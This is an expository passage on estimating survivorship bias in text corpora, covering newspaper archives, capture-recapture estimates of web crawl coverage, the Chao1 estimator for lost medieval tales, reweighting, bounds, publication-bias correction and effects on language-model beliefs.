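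Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Whose news?*, extended the comparison to the British Newspaper Archive, which had about 1,600 titles and 150 billion words in 2021. They estimate that it held about 20% of the titles once printed. For almost the whole period, the Liberal share of titles was about 10 percentage points higher in the archive than in the directories. Conservative papers were also overrepresented, but by less. Neutral and independent papers were underrepresented, generally by about 5 points.

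A complete list can also be used to calculate relative survival rates with the odds formula from the first section. If Liberal papers made up 30% of the titles in the directory and 40% of those in the archive, a Liberal paper was about 1.6 times as likely to enter the archive as a non-Liberal one.

The choice of newspapers in the archive affects the words a model would learn from. The words that most distinguished Liberal papers included "people", "public" and "miners", while those for Conservative papers included "gentry" and "earl". Neutral papers were distinguished by sporting terms, so the archive probably has too much party politics and too little sport.

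However, the list may be incomplete too. The main directory left out several suffragette publications that the archive includes. It also lists titles rather than issues, so it can't show how much text is missing. The text in the archive can also be damaged. The software that turned the scans into text made more errors on Liberal and neutral papers than on Conservative and independent ones, possibly because cheap newspapers used worse ink and paper.

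Researchers also have to decide what the collection should resemble. The overrepresentation of Liberal papers grew over time when measured against the directories, but shrank when measured against an equal share for each political group. Beelen and colleagues therefore compare the collection with several targets and present their method as a way to understand a collection's biases rather than correct them.

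### Estimating the total from overlaps

There is no directory of every page on the web, but two incomplete samples can give an estimate of the total. If one crawl collects n₁ pages, another collects n₂, and m pages appear in both, the estimate is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose two web crawls have 1,000 and 800 pages and share 400. The first crawl contains half of the second crawl's pages, so it probably contains about half of all pages, which implies a total of about 2,000. Together the crawls found 1,400 different pages, so about 600 are missing from both. Biologists use this method to count animals, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that others have used it to estimate the number of faults in a large program.

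The formula requires independent samples. Two crawlers that prefer the same pages will share too many of them, which makes the total look too small. Suppose the web has 1,000 popular pages and 1,000 obscure ones:

| | Popular pages | Obscure pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by crawler A | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Found by crawler B | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Found by both | 560 | 20 | 580 |
| Found by neither | 60 | 720 | 780 |

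The crawlers choose independently within each column, but both prefer popular pages. The formula gives 1,000 × 800 / 580, or about 1,380 pages, but there are 2,000. The crawlers found 1,220 different pages, so the estimate implies that about 160 are missing, when 780 are. Nearly all the missing pages are obscure.

This error can be large. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) describes how Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web in 1998 from overlaps between six search engines. Lawrence and Giles warned that their figure was a lower bound because the engines were not independent. In 2004, Dobra and Fienberg reanalyzed the data, allowing for some pages being easier to find than others, and got a total about 2.5 times as large.

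Paris and colleagues use repeated crawls by a single crawler instead. If each crawl collects a random fraction c of the available pages, and a fraction α of pages survives each year, the share of one crawl's pages that reappears in another crawl t years later is

overlap = c × αᵗ

The researchers fitted this curve to 15 crawls of German university websites made between 2013 and 2021 and estimated that 73% of pages survived each year. They then extended the curve back to t = 0, where no page has had time to disappear, and got an overlap of 46%. This is their estimate of how much of the crawlable material each crawl captured.

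The estimate may be too high, because a crawler favors the same pages every time it runs. If crawler A in the table ran twice at the same moment, 640 popular and 40 obscure pages would appear in both runs. The overlap of 68% would suggest that it covers 68% of the pages, although it covers half. Paris and colleagues look for this bias by checking how far each pair of crawls departs from the fitted curve. But a constant bias raises every overlap by the same proportion, so it would raise the whole curve and look like better coverage.

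A follow-up study, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), found that the web doesn't fit such a simple model. It estimated coverage for the German crawls and the domains in Common Crawl from 2020 to 2025, first from overlaps and then from how quickly successive crawls accumulate new addresses. The two estimates should agree if every address is equally likely to enter a crawl, but they disagreed for both archives.

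The researchers therefore divided the web into a permanent core, which every crawl captures in full, and a changing remainder. If the core is a fraction κ of the web, and each crawl captures a fraction c of the remainder, the core's share of a crawl is

κ / (κ + (1 − κ)c)

If the core is 10% of all addresses and the crawl captures 30% of the remainder (c = 30%), the core makes up 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.27), or 27%, of the crawl. This model removed most of the disagreement, but the two estimates of c still differed, which suggests that some addresses in the remainder are also easier to capture than others.

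Knowing how many pages are missing does not tell us what they say. To measure survivorship bias, researchers would have to estimate successes and failures separately. Suppose two independent databases of startups overlap as follows:

| | Database A | Database B | In both | In either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 400 | 300 | 240 | 460 | 500 |
| Failures | 300 | 200 | 60 | 440 | 1,000 |

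Successes make up 51% of the startups in the databases but 33% of the estimated total. If both databases miss the same obscure failures, as they probably do, the true share of successes is even lower.

### Estimating lost works from rare ones

A single collection can also contain evidence about what is missing, if it shows how many copies of each item survive. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, used this evidence to estimate how many medieval tales of chivalry and heroism have been lost. They counted the surviving documents that contain each known work in six languages and applied an estimator called Chao1, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

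missing works = (1 − 1/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here n is the number of surviving documents, f₁ is the number of works found in exactly one document, and f₂ is the number found in exactly two. If many works survive in only one document, many others have probably been lost completely.

The formula follows if documents survive at random, leaving an average of λ per work. By the Poisson distribution, the share of works with no surviving document is then e^(−λ), the share with one is λe^(−λ), and the share with two is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the share with one and dividing by twice the share with two gives e^(−λ), the share of works that is lost. The factor 1 − 1/n is a small correction.

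Across all six languages, 326 works survive in one document and 143 in two, which gives about 371 missing works. The table shows results for the six languages together and for four of them separately.

| | Known works | In one document | In two documents | Estimated original works | Works surviving | Documents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 179 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
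| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 415 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 162 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 232 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 1,170 | 68.3% | 9.0% |

The documents column comes from an extension of Chao1, which estimates how many more documents someone would have to find before every missing work had turned up. Its 9% estimate is close to the 7% that historians estimated for manuscripts in the Holy Roman Empire by checking which books in medieval library catalogs still exist. Those catalogs have survivorship bias too, because they come from protected collections and often leave out cheaper books.

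Chao1 gives only a minimum for the number of missing works if some rare works were more likely to survive than others. In the table, the separate estimates for the six languages add up to about 1,290 original works, but pooling the languages gives 1,170. The pooled estimate is lower because it ignores differences between languages. Differences within each language probably lower the estimates too. The English estimate is uncertain because it depends on only eight works each found in two documents.

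*On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) tested Chao1 on simulated manuscripts, where the true losses were known. At each time step, every manuscript had a small chance of being copied and a small chance of being destroyed. Chao1 overestimated the survival rate of works by a factor of two when applied to the surviving manuscripts.

The error on real manuscripts could be smaller, because the simulation did not match the historical distribution of surviving copies per work. It produced too few works that survive in very many copies. By matching the simulation to other features of the French tales, Camps and colleagues estimated that 40% to 50% of the works and about 1% of the manuscripts survive. The two methods roughly agree on the share of French works that survive, but their estimates for manuscripts differ by a factor of five.

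Researchers could apply Chao1 to a training corpus by counting the independent accounts of each failed project, but deciding which accounts are independent is hard. If one news agency reports a bankruptcy and 30 websites rewrite the story, the project appears in 31 documents although only one reporter noticed it. If most reported failures were copied this way, very few would appear exactly once, and Chao1 would give a very low estimate of the number missing.

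### Reweighting the survivors

If researchers know the survival rates, they can correct a count by weighting each surviving case by 1 divided by its survival rate. In the project example, people wrote up 12 successes, with a survival rate of 0.6, and 8 failures, with a survival rate of 0.1. The corrected totals are 12 / 0.6 = 20 successes and 8 / 0.1 = 80 failures, which are the true numbers.

This works because a case with a survival rate of 0.1 has a one in ten chance of surviving and counts ten times if it does, so it counts once on average. To estimate the share of successes, researchers need only the ratio of the survival rates for successes and failures. Rates of 0.06 and 0.01 would give 200 successes and 800 failures, so the share of successes would still be 20%.

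The result depends heavily on the lowest rate, which is usually the hardest to measure. If researchers assumed that people write up 20% of failures, they would estimate 40 failures and a success rate of 33%, but if they assumed 5%, they would estimate 160 failures and a success rate of 11%. Chance also affects the result. With a true rate of 10%, the number of failures written up would typically vary by about 3 from the expected 8, and each failure more or fewer changes the estimated total by 10.

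Reweighting can't recover a kind of case whose survival rate is zero. Suppose confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from writing about 30 of the 80 failures, and people write up 16% of the other 50. That also leaves 8 accounts. Weighting each by 1 / 0.16 gives an estimate of 50 failures, and a success rate of 29% instead of the true 20%. Nothing in the 8 accounts would reveal the other 30 failures. Similarly, Paris and colleagues point out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

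A developer could use the same weights in training by showing a model each account of failure more often. With the rates in the original example, each account of failure would need six times the weight of an account of success. This would correct the ratio of failures to successes, but the model would still learn about failure from only eight projects. If those were mostly large companies that collapsed in public, repeating their stories would teach the model nothing about small companies that ran out of money quietly. The model might also memorize the eight accounts.

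### Bounds without assumptions

When the survival rates are unknown, researchers can still work out which answers are possible. Suppose they know that 100 projects began and that 20 left a record, including 12 successes. If all 80 unrecorded projects failed, the success rate is 12%. If they all succeeded, it is 92%. In general,

P(S=1) × r ≤ true rate ≤ P(S=1) × r + P(S=0)

where r is the success rate among the recorded projects. The width of the range is P(S=0), the share of cases that are missing. Here it is 80 points. In Wald's example, where 380 of 400 planes returned, it would be only 5.

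This method requires the total number of cases, which is unknown for most subjects on the web. It is also only a weak test of a model's beliefs. A model that put the success rate at 95% would certainly be wrong, but the records can't rule out an answer of 60%.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. If unrecorded projects succeeded no more often than recorded ones, the true success rate is between 12% and 60%. That assumption is reasonable for projects whose owners prefer to advertise success, but it would be wrong for plane flights, since newspapers mostly report the crashes.

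Researchers can narrow the range better by investigating some of the missing cases. If they picked 20 of the 80 unrecorded projects at random and found that 2 had succeeded, they would estimate 8 successes among all 80, and an overall success rate of 20%. The estimate would be rough because the sample is small, but it wouldn't require any assumption about why people write. Franco and colleagues emailed TESS researchers for a similar purpose.

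### Modeling which results get published

For scientific studies, researchers can sometimes estimate relative survival rates from the published results alone. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, start from a study's z-score, its estimated effect divided by the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is statistically significant at the usual level. If p(z) is the probability that a result with that score is published, the published scores have the distribution

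f(z | ω) = p(z) φ(z − ω) / E[p(Z) | ω]

Here ω is the true effect in standard errors, and φ is the normal curve that the scores would follow without selection. The denominator is the overall chance that a study of this effect is published. The whole expression is the Bayes formula from the first section, applied to scores.

Suppose journals publish every significant result but only 10% of the others. To correct a published z-score, Andrews and Kasy find the true effect for which half of published z-scores would fall below the one observed. A z-score of 2.2 becomes about 1.1, because many published z-scores just above the significance threshold of 1.96 come from weak effects that were overestimated by chance. A z-score of 5 hardly changes.

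Researchers can estimate p(z) from replications. If every published study were repeated with a sample of the same size, and there were no selection, cases where only the original is significant should be as common as cases where only the replication is. If there are 40 of the first and 4 of the second, significant results were ten times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. This assumes that the replications are published whatever they find.

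Where no replications exist, researchers can compare precise studies with imprecise ones. An imprecise study needs a large estimate to be significant, so selection makes published effects larger in imprecise studies. This method assumes that true effects don't depend on precision, which would be wrong if, for example, researchers used small samples because they expected large effects.

Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments in economics. They estimated that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones when they used the replications, and 3.8% as likely when they used only the original studies. The correction raised the number of 95% confidence intervals that included zero from 2 to 12 of the 18. In psychology, significant results seemed to be over 100 times as likely to be published as those that missed even a looser standard of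 significance.

These ratios are much larger than the ratio of about three for TESS experiments, partly because they measure a different kind of selection. The economics replicators chose the most important significant finding from each paper, so the 2.9% is the relative chance that a result was published and chosen as the main finding, not the chance that a whole experiment was published.

The method estimates only relative probabilities of publication. Journals that publish all significant results and 3% of the others leave the same pattern in the published record as journals that publish a third of the significant results and 1% of the others. Andrews and Kasy can therefore correct the size of an effect but can't say how many studies are missing. Their correction also requires that every score has some chance of publication, and it can't fix errors caused by a study's bad design.

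The correction applies to numbers, so it can't rebalance the prose in a corpus, but it could help researchers test a model. They could ask the model how large various effects are, then compare its answers with the published and corrected estimates. Answers close to the published estimates would suggest that the model doesn't correct for publication bias.

### Removing more data and measuring the change

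Another approach is to make the selection stricter and see what changes. *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (Gupta and MacAvaney, 2022) does this with MS MARCO, a popular dataset for training and testing search systems. Annotators read each question and usually ten passages that one search system had found. If no passage contained the answer, the dataset's makers discarded the question for the search tasks. This removed 38% of the training questions and 45% of the development questions, which researchers use for testing.

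Most of the discarded questions were reasonable. Gupta and MacAvaney read 150 of them and found only 4 that were badly formed. They then ran four other search systems on 50 of the well-formed ones. The best system found an answer in its top ten results for 34 of the 50, and all four systems failed on only 15. The loss was also uneven, with 47% of the questions about numbers discarded but only 28% of those about locations.

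The researchers couldn't afford to have people annotate all the discarded questions, so they imitated stricter versions of the original process. For example, they kept only the questions whose answers appeared in the first passage or in the first five passages. They used these smaller sets to test search systems and train new ones.

In the tests, stricter selection lowered every system's score. The best system's score fell from 0.365 on all the surviving questions to 0.332 on those answered by the first passage. The ranking of the four systems stayed the same, so the dataset may still show which system is better even if its scores are wrong.

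Stricter selection also harmed training. Systems trained on the reduced data did up to 9.9% worse on versions of MS MARCO with more complete annotations, and up to 3.5% worse on a different collection. Other researchers had already trained and released the system that used all the data, so some of the difference may come from how they trained it. But the five-passage versions also tended to do better than the one-passage versions, and Gupta and MacAvaney trained both themselves.

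They conclude that recovering the discarded questions might improve search systems further. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the tenth passage, which it may not, because questions that no system can answer would add nothing to the training data. The study also measured how well models rank passages, not what the models believe about the world.

### From a gap in the text to a model's belief

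The same idea could connect a gap in a corpus to a model's beliefs. Researchers would train several copies of a model on equal amounts of text with fewer and fewer accounts of failure, then ask each copy how often projects succeed. A simple description of the results would be

log(odds of success in the model's answer) = a + b × log(selection ratio)

The selection ratio is the survival rate of successes divided by that of failures. If b is 0, the selection does not affect the model's answers. If b is 1, the odds in its answers rise in proportion to the odds in the text. Anything that makes all copies of the model more optimistic by the same amount, such as post-training, changes a but not b. The table shows invented results for a corpus in which successes were already six times as likely as failures to survive.

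| Accounts of failure kept | Selection ratio | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 30% |
| Half | 12 | 35% |
| A quarter | 24 | 39% |

Each time the ratio doubles, the odds in the answer rise by a factor of about 1.23, so b is about 0.3. Undoing the original selection would divide the odds by 6^0.3, or about 1.7, which lowers the answer from 30% to 20%. In this example, missing failures added 10 points to the model's answer but 40 points to the success rate in the text.

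The weakest step is extrapolating from a ratio of 6 back to 1, because none of the copies was trained on text with a ratio below 6. The effect of adding 4chan text first grew and then reversed, so a straight line may not hold outside the tested range. Researchers could test the extrapolation by adding some real accounts of failure, perhaps from interviews with the founders of companies that closed quietly, and checking whether the answer fell as much as the line predicted.

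An easier test is to compare one existing model's errors across many fields, as *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* suggests doing for areas of medicine. For each field with a register, researchers would measure the selection ratio in the text and the model's error, which is the log odds in its answer minus the log odds in the register. If the error is larger in fields with stronger selection, the model is probably reproducing the text's bias.

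However, mistakes in the registers could produce a false result, because researchers use the registers to calculate both the selection ratio and the model's error. A register that missed half of a field's failures would make both look too small by the same factor. Several such mistakes would make the two quantities rise and fall together even if the model ignored selection. Researchers could avoid this by calculating the selection ratio from one source and the model's error from another, such as a separate survey.

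Fields also differ in ways other than selection. A field where records of failure rarely survive may have less text of every kind, which could make the model's answers about it less accurate regardless of selection. And, as with the cancer trials, the training text may include the true rates for fields with a register, so accurate answers there wouldn't show how accurate the model is in fields without one.
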